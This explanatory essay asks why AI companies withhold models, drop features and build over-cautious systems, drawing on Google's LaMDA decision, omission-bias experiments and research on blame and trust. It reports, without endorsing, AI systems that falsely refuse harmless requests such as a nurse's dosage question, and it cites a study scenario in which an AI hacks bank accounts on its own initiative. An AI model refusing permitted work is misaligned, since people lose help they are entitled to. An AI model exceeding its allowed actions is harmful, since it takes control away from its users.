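# Reputational Asymmetry and Caution in AI Organizations

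## The claim and its rivals

Reputational asymmetry is the tendency to blame an organization more for a harm it caused than for an equally large benefit it failed to provide. It is one explanation for why AI companies keep working models private, drop features and build systems that refuse harmless requests. A chatbot that gives one user dangerous medical advice can bring its maker headlines and a lawsuit. Withholding the chatbot brings neither, even if it would have given good advice to thousands of other people. Other possible explanations include real dangers in the products, laws that discourage release and the cost of computing.

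### Google's meeting of December 2022

Google's leaders stated the reputational motive unusually directly in December 2022. OpenAI, then a far smaller company, had released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November and gained more than a million users in five days. Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), but had let the public try it only in limited demonstrations. At an all-staff meeting, according to Entrepreneur's *'It's Super Important We Get This Right'*, an employee asked whether this was a "missed opportunity for Google, considering we've had LaMDA for a while?" Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, answered that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk". Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, said that Google needed to be "bold and responsible" and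 to balance the two.

CNBC first reported the meeting, and other outlets repeated its account with small differences. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* attributes the remark about reputational risk to Pichai and Dean together, while Entrepreneur attributes it to Dean alone. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* adds the reasoning behind the remark, which was that a startup had little to lose, while mistakes by a Google chatbot could damage trust in the company's established products, above all its search engine.

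Dean said that chatbots met "a need that people seem to have", as 9to5Google reported, and then discussed their bias, toxic language and tendency to make things up. Google's leaders could therefore see a benefit in releasing a chatbot but still held back.

The remark carries some weight because it came from people with a say in the decision, speaking to their own staff within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. But those staff were asking whether management had let a rival get ahead, and it is more comfortable to say that the company chose to wait than that it fell behind. In Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave both explanations. He said that Google was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things", and also that it had underinvested in computing and had not taken the transformer, the design behind modern language models,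 seriously enough after its own researchers published it.

Outsiders at the time made a similar comparison between large and small companies. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that Google, Meta and about half a dozen startups had technology equivalent to OpenAI's. He said Google and Meta had no product like ChatGPT because the systems had "major flaws" and because established companies have more to lose than "cash-hungry startups", according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls ChatGPT "not particularly innovative"*. Carpenter (2023) reported in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative.'* that many observers shared his view of Google's slower pace.

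If LeCun was right about the technology, the comparison is useful because companies with similar systems but different reputations at stake made different choices. However, it does not isolate the effect of reputation. Google also had far more users than OpenAI, so a bad answer from a Google chatbot could have misled more people. Concern for those people alone would have given Google some reason to move more slowly.

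### The basic terms

A visible harm has an identifiable victim or event that someone can trace to the organization. A forgone benefit is the good that would have followed if the organization had released the product or answered the request. For LaMDA, the visible harm would have been something like a screenshot of the chatbot insulting a user under Google's logo. The forgone benefit was whatever help people would have gotten from it in the months when they could not use it. No screenshot could show that loss, and most of the people who missed out never knew about it.

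A precautionary choice is a decision to withhold, delay, restrict, drop or refuse something because it might cause harm. The term is neutral, since some of these choices are wise and others are wasteful. A precautionary choice can also be partial. In August 2022, according to Gizmodo, Google let people talk to LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen, which limited conversations to a set of structured scenarios. Users got a little of the benefit and had little room to draw out anything embarrassing.

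Reputational asymmetry exists only when people blame a company more for a harm than for a missing benefit of about the same size. Blaming a company more for a death than for an hour of wasted time doesn't count, because people are responding to the difference in size.

### Expected value for everyone and for the company

The usual standard for judging a choice under uncertainty is its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* says a rational agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is. The entry treats this as a theory of how people should decide, but economists have often used the same theory to make a separate claim about how people do decide.

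The rule doesn't specify whose gains and losses to count. Social expected value is the sum of benefits and harms to everyone affected, each weighted by its probability. Private expected value is the same sum limited to the organization's own gains and losses, including those to its reputation.

Suppose a company has built an AI feature and puts the chance of a serious incident at 5 percent. If there is no incident, users gain $100 million in value and the company earns $10 million. If there is one, the company shuts the feature down before anyone has gained from it, outsiders suffer $400 million in harm, and the company loses $300 million through lawsuits, bad press and lost customers. The upper half of the table below shows this case. The lower half is the same except that the harm to outsiders is $3 billion and is hard to trace, so the company loses only $100 million.

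| Case (millions of dollars) | Release goes well (95%) | Incident (5%) | Expected value of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable harm: company only | +10 | −300 | −5.5 |
| Traceable harm: everyone | +110 | −700 | +69.5 |
| Untraceable harm: company only | +10 | −100 | +4.5 |
| Untraceable harm: everyone | +110 | −3,100 | −50.5 |

With the traceable harm, releasing the feature is worth $69.5 million to society as a whole but costs the company $5.5 million on average. The social figure is, if anything, too low, because some of the customers who leave would take their money to a competitor, and that part of the company's loss is not a loss to society. A company that withholds the feature here has correctly worked out what is safest for itself.

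The relevant contrast is between what is best for everyone and what is safest for the company. Asking whether caution comes from "reputation or expected value" is slightly misleading, because a company can be right to include the risk of blame when it calculates its own expected value.

The asymmetry in this example is that the company pays nothing for the $100 million that users did not get. Withholding has a private value of zero only for that reason. If disappointed users cost the company even $6 million in lost goodwill, release would become the better choice for the company as well. The same reasoning gives a general formula for the highest probability of harm at which a company would still release.

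The untraceable harm leads to the opposite error, in which the company gains from a release that leaves society as a whole worse off. Both errors appear in recent economic models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the decision whether to publish an AI system's weights (the numbers needed to run it) and shows how a laboratory can prefer more restriction than society would choose. Controlled access protects the laboratory's subscription revenue, its usage data and its hold over the businesses that build on its model. The laboratory keeps those gains whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer, and it does not bear the harm to defenders who could have used the model. But the same laboratory may publish too freely if publication undercuts a competitor or establishes a technical standard while other people bear the harm from misuse.

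*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models the tendency to deploy too much AI, using a firm that gains from capable AI but risks a security breach by using it. If *p* is the probability of a breach and *L* is the firm's loss from one, the firm's expected loss is *p* × *L*. Outsiders lose a further *e* × *L* in a breach, so society's expected loss is (1 + *e*) × *p* × *L*. The firm ignores *e*, so whenever *e* is above zero, it deploys at least as much AI as would be best for society, and often more.

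A company can be too cautious about some harms and too careless about others, because blame depends on whether people can see where a harm came from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source". Reputational asymmetry therefore predicts caution about harms that are easy to trace, rather than general timidity. A company moved by it would be very careful to avoid a screenshot of an offensive output and might be quite careless about a slow harm spread across millions of people.

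### Other explanations for the same decisions

The simplest rival explanation is that the danger is real and large, so holding back has the higher expected value for society. The relevant danger is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with other available tools. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this explanation as a game between an AI laboratory, an attacker and a defender. When the laboratory gives each new model to both sides at once, moving from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's Mythos raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves the defender about as well off as before. When the laboratory gives the newest model only to the defender and the attacker stays one generation behind, the frequency of attacks falls to 0.26 and the defender's welfare rises from −13.22 to −9.47 on the game's scale. The exact figures depend on the parameters chosen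 for the game, but they show that a laboratory with no concern for its image could have good reason to delay a public release.

Another explanation is that companies hold back because they fear lawsuits or new rules. Curry (2022), in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*, reported that James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, warned that AI brings "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges". The article presents caution partly as a way to keep regulators from intervening, although that motive appears in its summary and not in Manyika's quoted words. Legal and reputational fears are hard to separate because one incident can set off both. Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* quotes a list of five guesses at why Amazon had not put a ChatGPT-style model into its voice assistant, Alexa. One of them cites both Amazon's wish not to be sued and damage to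 its brand.

A third possibility is that the company lacks the money or computing capacity to serve the product to everyone who wants it. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2023) thought ChatGPT was too inaccurate and too expensive to run to seriously threaten Google's search business. Google is still short of computing capacity, even at its present scale. PPC Land reported that Pichai said in April 2026 that "we are supply-constrained" and that he spends an hour a week reviewing which teams get computing power. Because he was describing conditions in 2026, his remark is weak evidence of why Google held back LaMDA in 2022.

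Some critics suspect that companies withhold models for publicity, since calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises its power. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that AI developers often benefit from claiming that their models are more powerful than others. This explanation fits a dramatic public announcement that a model is being withheld, but it fits Google's meeting poorly, because Dean spent his answer on what chatbots get wrong.

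Finally, the product may not be good enough yet. Pichai has leaned towards this account in later interviews. He told the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026 that the LaMDA version he saw was "a lot more toxic" and had not been fully trained on human feedback, which makes a chatbot better behaved. Google "couldn't have possibly put it out at that time", he said, and also had "a higher bar, maybe", because it had long cared about the quality of search results. Six months earlier, NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* quoted him as saying that LaMDA had not reached a level where "people would have been okay with Google putting out that product".

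That last remark makes it harder to separate the quality explanation from the reputational one. Insulting people is a flaw in the chatbot itself, but whether people would accept the insults from Google in particular depends on what they expect of Google. If OpenAI could release a flawed chatbot and Google could not release a similar one, then Google's bar was higher partly because of its reputation.

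Competition mostly pushes companies towards release. A company that delays a model for further testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. A rival's launch can also make release less risky for those who follow. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* argued that OpenAI would draw criticism that would otherwise have gone to Google, and that users would learn to treat chatbots with some skepticism. Google had publicly demonstrated its own chatbot, Bard, by February 2023, though Mollman (2023) reports that the demonstration went badly.

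### Three kinds of decision

These explanations apply to decisions of different sizes. The largest are decisions to withhold a whole model, delay it or give it only to selected users, as Google did with LaMDA. Senior people make these decisions, which are rare and often leave a public record of reasons. Rivals and journalists may notice the missing model, so the forgone benefit is sometimes visible.

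Companies also drop or never launch individual features, such as a more talkative Alexa. The forgone benefit is much harder to see in these cases, because customers seldom complain about a feature they have never heard of, and a company has little reason to announce that it decided against one.

Cautious refusals are the smallest decisions and by far the most numerous. An AI system may decline a request itself, or a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers, may block what it classifies as risky. A false refusal occurs when a harmless request is refused, blocked or passed to a weaker model. A nurse who asks about a lethal dose so she can avoid giving one, and gets no answer, knows she has lost something. But her loss is small and private, while a poisoning traced to the chatbot's answer could be in the news for weeks. The company decided how to handle questions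 like hers when it trained the system and set how readily the classifier should block, so no executive considers each one individually.

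## Why harm done is blamed more than benefit withheld

Suppose one user poisons a relative with a chatbot's help, and a nurse whose question the chatbot didn't answer loses a patient to an overdose she could have prevented. One person dies in each case, but the company seems to have caused the first death and to have had no part in the second. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge harm by action as worse than equal harm by inaction. It is narrower than reputational asymmetry, which compares a harm with a missing benefit of any kind, but researchers have tested it far more thoroughly.

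### Experiments on acts and omissions

In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave 57 students a story about a tennis tournament. John, a club player, has reached the final against the professional Ivan Lendl. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing to Lendl. In another, Lendl orders it unprompted and John says nothing. Either way, Lendl gets a stomach ache and John wins, as he had hoped.

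The students read the endings side by side and rated John's immorality on a 100-point scale. Thirty-seven of the 57 (65 percent) rated his silence less bad than recommending the dressing, and only one rated it worse. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police to protect someone she knows or keeps quiet while they charge the wrong driver. Thirty-nine students (68 percent) rated her silence less bad, and none rated it worse. Among students who saw a difference, the gap averaged about 28 points, but for five of them it was a single point. About a third saw no difference.

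John and the witness both want an innocent person to suffer, so they are poor models of an AI company. Vaccination is a closer comparison, because a parent who vaccinates a child is trying to help and accepts some risk of doing harm. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov (1994) describe a study they published in 1990. Participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children, and participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate.

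A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept any vaccine death rate below the flu's 10 in 10,000. Most participants answered well below 9, and their average answer was about 5. In effect, they treated one death from the vaccine as about as bad as two from the flu. A parent with a limit of 5 would refuse a vaccine that killed 7 children in 10,000, leaving the child in greater danger. Some participants would accept no risk from the vaccine.

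Spranca and colleagues found a weaker version of the same reluctance in another medical choice. An infection had a 20 percent chance of causing brain damage, and a treatment that would stop it had a 15 percent chance of causing the same damage. Participants did not favor the riskier option of doing nothing in most comparisons, but they did in 19 of 144, or 13 percent. When the researchers swapped the probabilities, making treatment riskier, participants favored treatment in only 3 of 144. One person who leaned towards inaction granted that treatment was slightly safer, "but the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred." A company worried about its reputation might reason the same way.

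### How well the result holds up

Some researchers doubt that omission bias is as general as these results suggest. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether parents' reluctance to vaccinate shows a bias towards inaction. Critics have objected that some people hold life-and-death beliefs about vaccination that they will not trade off at all, and that asking people for the highest death rate they would accept is a complicated way to find out whether they would vaccinate. Critics also suspected that the effect depends on showing people both versions of a story, which may prompt them to draw a distinction they otherwise would not.

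Jamison, Yay and Feldman tested that last suspicion in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (2020). They registered their plan in advance and gave the tennis and witness stories to 313 Americans online, but each person read only one ending of each story. People who read about a harmful act still rated the actor as more immoral, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the witness story. A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen reader of the harmful act would give a harsher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the other ending roughly 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the ending made no difference. Readers of the harmful act also awarded the victim more compensation, by 0.53 and 0.40 standard deviations.

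Yeung, Yay and Feldman later pooled 49 effects from 21 samples in a meta-analysis. The average effect was again 0.45 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true average could be small or quite large. They found some signs of publication bias (studies with positive results were more likely to be published), so the true average may be somewhat lower than 0.45.

They also found stronger effects for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, which fits the modest result of the brain-damage experiment. But an executive who feels no pull towards inaction may still hold a product back because she expects outsiders to blame the company more for acting than for holding back.

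### Why people judge acts more harshly

One proposed explanation is that people see an act as causing the harm and an omission as merely allowing it. Among the students who showed the bias in the tennis story, 26 gave clear answers about causation. Of these, 22 said John played a larger part in causing the harm when he recommended the dressing, and that this justified their harsher rating.

In later experiments, Spranca and colleagues separated the features that usually distinguish acts from omissions. One feature that mattered by itself was whether the harm would have happened without the person there. In one story, a soldier wants to miss a radio message that would send him on a difficult mission. In one ending, he is blocking the antenna and fails to move. In another, the antenna already points the wrong way and he fails to turn it. He does nothing in either ending, but 14 of 27 participants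 judged him more harshly for blocking the antenna.

A company that withholds a product does well when judged by whether it left people worse off than they would have been without the company. When Google kept LaMDA private, people were about where they would have been if Google had never built it. Someone harmed by a released chatbot can point out that the chatbot would not exist without the company.

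People may also infer a stronger intention from an act than from an omission. Spranca and colleagues tried to rule this out by rewriting the tennis story so that John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it himself. Of the 36 participants, 33 said that John's intention was the same in both endings. Ten of those 33 still judged the recommendation more immoral than the silence, and none judged the silence more immoral. Intention therefore cannot explain the whole bias. It may explain part of it, because that share is much smaller than the 65 percent in the first experiment, but the researchers had changed other details too.

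Outside the laboratory, observers rarely know what anyone intended. Jamison and colleagues found that people who read only one ending saw acts as more intentional than omissions, by 0.28 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.58 in the witness story. The differences for causation were smaller, at 0.27 and 0.21, but that question asked whether the actor *understood* that the behavior would affect the victim, which is closer to foresight. A product launch is plainly deliberate because it has a date and an announcement, while a decision not to launch often looks from outside as if nobody decided anything.

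Another explanation is that social norms more often forbid harmful acts than require helpful ones. Theft is a crime, but in most places failing to help the victim of a theft is not. In an example close to the AI case, Baron and Ritov wrote in 1994 that the law held drug companies liable for harm from well-made, compulsory vaccines, but not for harm from failing to produce vaccines.

Laboratory games played for real money provide some evidence on norms. One player could press a red button to gain 40 units of the game's currency, which cost a victim 120. Other players could press a green button to restore the victim's money, at a cost of 40. If nobody did, a bystander could propose fines for everyone who had contributed to the loss. Afterwards, 51 percent of players said it was fairer to punish the harmful act than the failure to help, 30 percent said the two were equally fair, and 19 percent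 thought it was fairer to punish the failure to help. Players who saw a large difference in fairness fined harmful acts much more heavily than failures to help, while those who saw none fined the two almost equally. However, players may have adopted a view of fairness that justified fines they had already proposed.

In a second version of the game, bystanders proposed fines about three and a half times as large for pressing red as for not pressing green. Players also rated pressing red as more of a cause of the loss (5.3 versus 4.4 on a seven-point scale). Those ratings did not predict whom they punished, but 23 groups could easily be too few to detect a connection.

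Many players in the first version punished both kinds of behavior. Of the 110 who proposed any fine when they could have fined both, 86 at least once fined someone for failing to help. The duty to help was unusually clear in this game, since players could see the loss and knew what it would cost to reverse it. An AI company has no comparable duty to give any particular person a general chatbot. If it withheld a working cancer treatment, people might well think it had a duty to provide it.

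The last proposed cause, for which the evidence is thinner, is that the victims of an action are identifiable, while the people who miss a benefit are known only as a statistic. Baron and Ritov report that reluctance to vaccinate fell sharply when participants learned that the vaccine would kill the same children who would otherwise have died of flu. But an action usually harms different people from those it saves. They also mention an argument against seeding hurricanes (treating the clouds to weaken the storm), even where this would reduce total harm. The argument is that the altered storm would hurt different people, and whoever ordered the seeding would be responsible for harming them. Releasing an AI system raises the same problem, because the person it misleads is seldom the person it helps.

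But the brain-damage experiment gives little support to the idea that identifying the victim drives the bias. Participants made the choice as a physician with one patient, as the patient, and as a public health official deciding for many people. If having a single victim mattered most, participants should have shown the weakest preference for inaction as the official. Their preference in that role was the strongest, if anything, although the differences were not statistically reliable. None of the patients had a name or a story, so this was only a partial test.

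People judged an act much the same whether or not bystanders could see it. Only 4 of 27 participants thought that pocketing someone else's change from a shop counter was worse when other people could see it. But these participants already knew the full story, and people cannot blame a company for a decision they never hear about. DeScioli and colleagues found that omission bias shrinks when there is physical evidence that the person chose the omission. A leaked memo about a shelved product could have the same effect.

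### Who gets the blame when an AI system does harm

A company has reason to fear blame only if the blame falls on it. When an AI system does harm, people can also blame the system itself, its user or even the victim.

People seem to judge a company less harshly when a simple algorithm is at fault than when a person is. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Abi (2021) compared reactions to the same error made by an algorithm or a person. The research comprised 10 studies with 2,999 participants, according to *Sorry, Siri*, an article from Srinivasan's business school, Texas McCombs. In one study, participants read that an investment firm had lost its customers' money. They rated the firm 4.55 on average when a financial algorithm was at fault and 3.63 when a manager was. When there was no error, firms that relied on algorithms and firms that relied on employees scored about the same (5.55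 and 5.31).

The difference also affected what people did with their own money. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a 150-cent payment through an electronics retailer that had run an offensive advertisement. They gave about 21 cents on average when an algorithm had designed the advertisement and about 8 cents when managers had. Srinivasan and Abi attribute this to people seeing less of a mind in an algorithm and so holding it less responsible.

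That leniency shrank or disappeared when the algorithm seemed more like a person. The table shows the average ratings of three organizations after an error, where higher numbers mean a better opinion.

| Organization and type of error | Algorithm at fault | Person at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Investment firm, unnamed algorithm | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| Investment firm, algorithm named "Charles" | 3.74 | 3.63 |
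| Twitter, ordinary algorithm | 4.76 | 4.20 |
| Twitter, machine-learning algorithm | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| University admissions, error with test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| University admissions, error in judging personality | 3.76 | 4.28 |

A modern chatbot often has a name, learns from data and answers questions that call for judgment, so its maker should probably expect about as much blame for its mistakes as for an employee's. However, these studies compared two sources of error, and all of them concerned errors that had already happened.

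Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, asked how people divide blame between an AI system, its developer and the organization that uses it. In three studies, 1,153 participants read about a system that rejected a job applicant or gave a hospital patient low priority. Participants heavily blamed both the developer and the organization. Blaming the machine as well did not reduce the developer's share.

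Developers were blamed more when the system gave an unfair reason for its decision, such as the patient's gender. The outcome mattered more for how much blame the organization using the system received. In one study, a woman with symptoms of a heart attack waits eight hours, then either gets medication or dies. The hospital and its AI system make the same mistake in both versions, but participants blamed the hospital more when she died. So even if a company judges a release by what it knew at the time, it can expect the public to judge it partly by the outcome.

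The heart attack story also shows that people blame organizations for some omissions, since the hospital's fault was failing to treat the patient in time. A hospital has a duty to care for a patient it has admitted. The job applicant's case is closer to a forgone benefit. Participants rated the harmfulness of her rejection at only 3.86 on a scale from 0 to 6, and Lima and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen it as a lost opportunity rather than a clear harm.

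People also blame an AI system more, and its user less, when the system acts more independently. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told participants about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 86.7 out of 100 and the AI's at 47.4. When the user had only asked for money and the system chose to hack, the AI's blame rose to 73.7 and the user's fell to 49.7. Participants also saw the developer as a major cause, even though it was furthest removed from the theft. Adding the developer to the story reduced the user's perceived causal role, but not the AI's. Developers of more independent systems will probably find it harder to shift blame to users.

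Some of the blame still goes to others instead of the company. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave 199 American mock jurors cases that included a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. At first, 36 percent of jurors assigned some of the fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. Some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 percent of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. Nguyen and colleagues also cite Hans, who found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals.

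Studies of blame and self-driving cars conflict, partly because they compare different situations. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the automated driver less when it shared a car with a human and both made mistakes, while Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more across the situations they tested. Lima and colleagues cite evidence that people hold developers more responsible when a car is fully autonomous, and drivers more responsible when it is only partly autonomous. They also cite a finding that people overreact to crashes by self-driving cars, and reports that people vandalized such cars after one killed a pedestrian.

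Even a self-driving car that is safer than a human driver will sometimes crash, and its maker can expect to be blamed. If the maker delays the car instead, people will keep dying in ordinary crashes, and the public will blame the human drivers.

Blame can also spread beyond the company responsible. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports that people hold one AI system's wrongdoing against others, so a company might suffer for a rival's mistake. The same paper cites earlier studies in which people blamed service robots less than the firms that deployed them.

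### Releasing compared with withholding

All of these AI experiments begin with a system already in use. No published experiment appears to compare blame for releasing a harmful AI system with blame for withholding a helpful one. The premise that AI organizations are blamed more for harm done than for benefit withheld is therefore an inference from related cases, mainly the experiments on omission bias and the legal treatment of drug companies.

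One difficulty with the inference is that an omission in the classic experiments leaves someone injured or dead, while a forgone benefit is often just a missed improvement. Baron and Ritov have some evidence on missed gains. They asked 62 students about two investors who each made 6,000 shekels and could have made 10,000. Forty-two thought the investor who had kept his old shares would feel better than the one who had switched to new ones, and the same number said so when both investors had lost money. One explanation is that people treat the result of doing nothing as the starting point and weigh a loss from it more heavily than an equal gain. But regret is different from blame, and in the tennis and witness stories, Jamison and colleagues found instead that people expected more regret from the person who had stayed silent.

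The asymmetry could be larger for AI companies than these experiments suggest, because the experiments make the harm from inaction obvious. Spranca and colleagues told participants exactly what happened to Lendl because John kept quiet, but nobody can tell the public which patients a withheld medical chatbot would have helped. The asymmetry could also be smaller, because John hoped Lendl would fall ill, whereas a company that releases a medical chatbot usually hopes to help people, and observers may forgive an honest mistake more readily.

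An experiment could separate some of these effects. One group would read about a company whose medical chatbot gave advice that killed ten people, and another about a company that withheld a chatbot that would have saved ten. Only some readers in each group would learn who the ten were. If people blamed the two companies equally once they knew who had died, withholding would be safer for a company mainly because its victims are hard to identify. If they still blamed the first company more, publicizing forgone benefits would weaken the incentive to withhold but not remove it.

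## How an incident becomes a cost to the organization and its staff

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Later that month, California suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) notes that Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. By the end of the year, Cruise's chief executive had resigned, and the company had dismissed several other executives and cut about a quarter of its jobs. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business a year later.

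The regulator objected to how Cruise had described the accident as well as to the accident itself, and General Motors was already losing large sums on Cruise. Managers at other AI companies would therefore be oversimplifying if they concluded that a single injury can close a business. But the case does show how the effects of one injury can reach the regulator, then the parent company and finally the staff.

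### From an accident to public alarm

The size of the public reaction to an accident often has little to do with how many people it hurts. In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that some accidents matter mainly as signals of future danger. The public learns little about trains from a crash that kills dozens of people. After a much smaller accident with an unfamiliar technology, people may conclude that nobody fully controls it and that worse accidents will follow. The human driver who hit the pedestrian in San Francisco raised no new doubts about human driving, but the driverless taxi that hit her next raised doubts about every car running the same software.

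Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) built a broader framework around this idea in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. Their main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They judged that the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the utility that owned the plant. It also led to stricter regulation, more public opposition to nuclear power and reduced operation of reactors worldwide.

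Kasperson and colleagues describe amplification in two stages. First, information about an accident passes through "amplification stations", which include scientists, the news media, activist groups, public agencies and people's friends. Each passes on only some of what it receives, and may add an interpretation or a symbol, such as "big business". Second, people respond to the version that reaches them, and their responses produce secondary impacts, such as lost sales, political pressure, new rules and higher insurance costs. Some of these impacts fall on other companies or even other technologies. Kasperson and colleagues suggest, for example, that Three Mile Island may have increased public concern about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering.

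The same process can also make a risk seem smaller. Kasperson and colleagues list indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as serious hazards that drew relatively little public interest. They also observe that indirect costs often depend less on the number of deaths or injuries than on whether people think the responsible institutions were adequate and whether they can blame someone. A company therefore has most to fear from an accident that is new, easy to describe and clearly its responsibility.

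Kasperson and colleagues argue that conventional risk analysis leaves out the wider effects of an accident, and that the amplified public reaction can correct for this omission. An early accident with a new technology also provides information about how the technology will behave later. To that extent, a company that fears public alarm is responding to something society should care about too.

Kasperson and colleagues call their framework "fledgling" and leave open whether it could ever predict which accidents will cause an uproar. This is an important weakness, since almost any reaction fits a theory that allows for both amplification and its opposite. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) builds similar links into a simulation of the AI industry. In the simulation, an incident reaches users, regulators and investors in the same monthly round, and bad press makes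 more of a company's users consider switching. But the paper assumes these links in order to study the design of AI tests, so it gives no evidence of how strong they are.

### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

An incident would be especially harmful if a company could not easily win back the trust it lost. Slovic argued in 1993 that trust usually builds slowly but that one mishap can destroy it instantly. He and his colleagues had given people 45 statements about the management of a nuclear power plant and asked how each would change their trust in the managers. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reanalyzed the answers, which ran from −7 to +7. The negative statements lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, while the positive ones raised it by 3.07.

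However, many people already disliked nuclear power, and people tend to accept news that fits what they believe. To separate the two explanations, Eiser and White told participants that the same six good and six bad events had happened either in the nuclear industry or in the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively. Bad news had the larger effect for nuclear power, as in Slovic's study, but for pharmaceuticals good news raised trust more than bad news lowered it.

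A survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food had more mixed results. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found that people with clear views for or against it interpreted events to fit those views. Among people with intermediate views, bad news still had more effect than good news. After an incident, an AI company might therefore keep the trust of its enthusiasts and still lack that of its critics, but lose the trust of many undecided people.

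Even a disaster may change attitudes less than the idea of fragile trust implies. Eiser and two colleagues happened to survey people in Britain about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and surveyed the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well.

The asymmetry also depends on the kind of news people receive. Eiser and White divided Slovic's statements into single events, such as an accident at a plant in another state, and general policies, such as careful training of employees. They ran a new study to compare the two, using a scale from −3 to +3. The table shows the average change in trust, ignoring its direction.

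| Type of news about a nuclear plant | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Slovic's statements: single event | 2.50 | 5.10 |
| Slovic's statements: general policy | 3.64 | 4.35 |
| New study: single event | 0.83 | 1.55 |
| New study: general policy | 1.69 | 1.68 |

In both studies, a bad event had about twice the effect of a good one. For policies the gap was much smaller, and in the new study there was no gap. Slovic's explanation was that bad events are usually specific, while good ones are hard to count. He asked how many positive events make up one day of safe operation at a nuclear plant. AI companies have the same difficulty, because a chatbot's harmful answer is a specific event while its millions of useful answers are routine. Eiser and White's results suggest that a company would do better to publicize a credible safety policy than individual success stories.

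All of these results except the Chernobyl survey come from people rating hypothetical news or answering a questionnaire about it. They show the asymmetry in trust under some conditions, particularly for single events and for industries that people already dislike, but they do not show that a company loses customers or money.

### Share prices after an incident

Researchers usually estimate the financial cost with an event study. They use the movement of the overall market to estimate how a company's share price would have moved without the incident, then subtract that from the actual movement over a few days around the incident. The difference is the abnormal return. An abnormal return of −2 percent means the return on the company's shares was 2 percentage points lower than expected.

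*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) gives the largest estimate for AI, an average short-term abnormal return of −21.04 percent after AI incidents. It also reports a loss of 0.13 percent over three days for the financial industry as a whole. The −21.04 percent figure is a poor guide to what a typical AI company should expect. The study covered only five American firms, and if four lost 1 percent each and the fifth lost everything, the average would be −20.8 percent. The firms with AI incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower cash flow than firms without them. The incidents may have damaged the firms, or weak firms may be more likely to have incidents and to suffer badly from any bad news.

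A larger event study, of 120 AI service failures at listed companies, also found that share prices fell and that smaller firms lost more. This complicates the argument Google's leaders made in 2022 that a big company has more to lose than a startup. A big company has more dollars at stake, but one incident usually affects a smaller share of its business.

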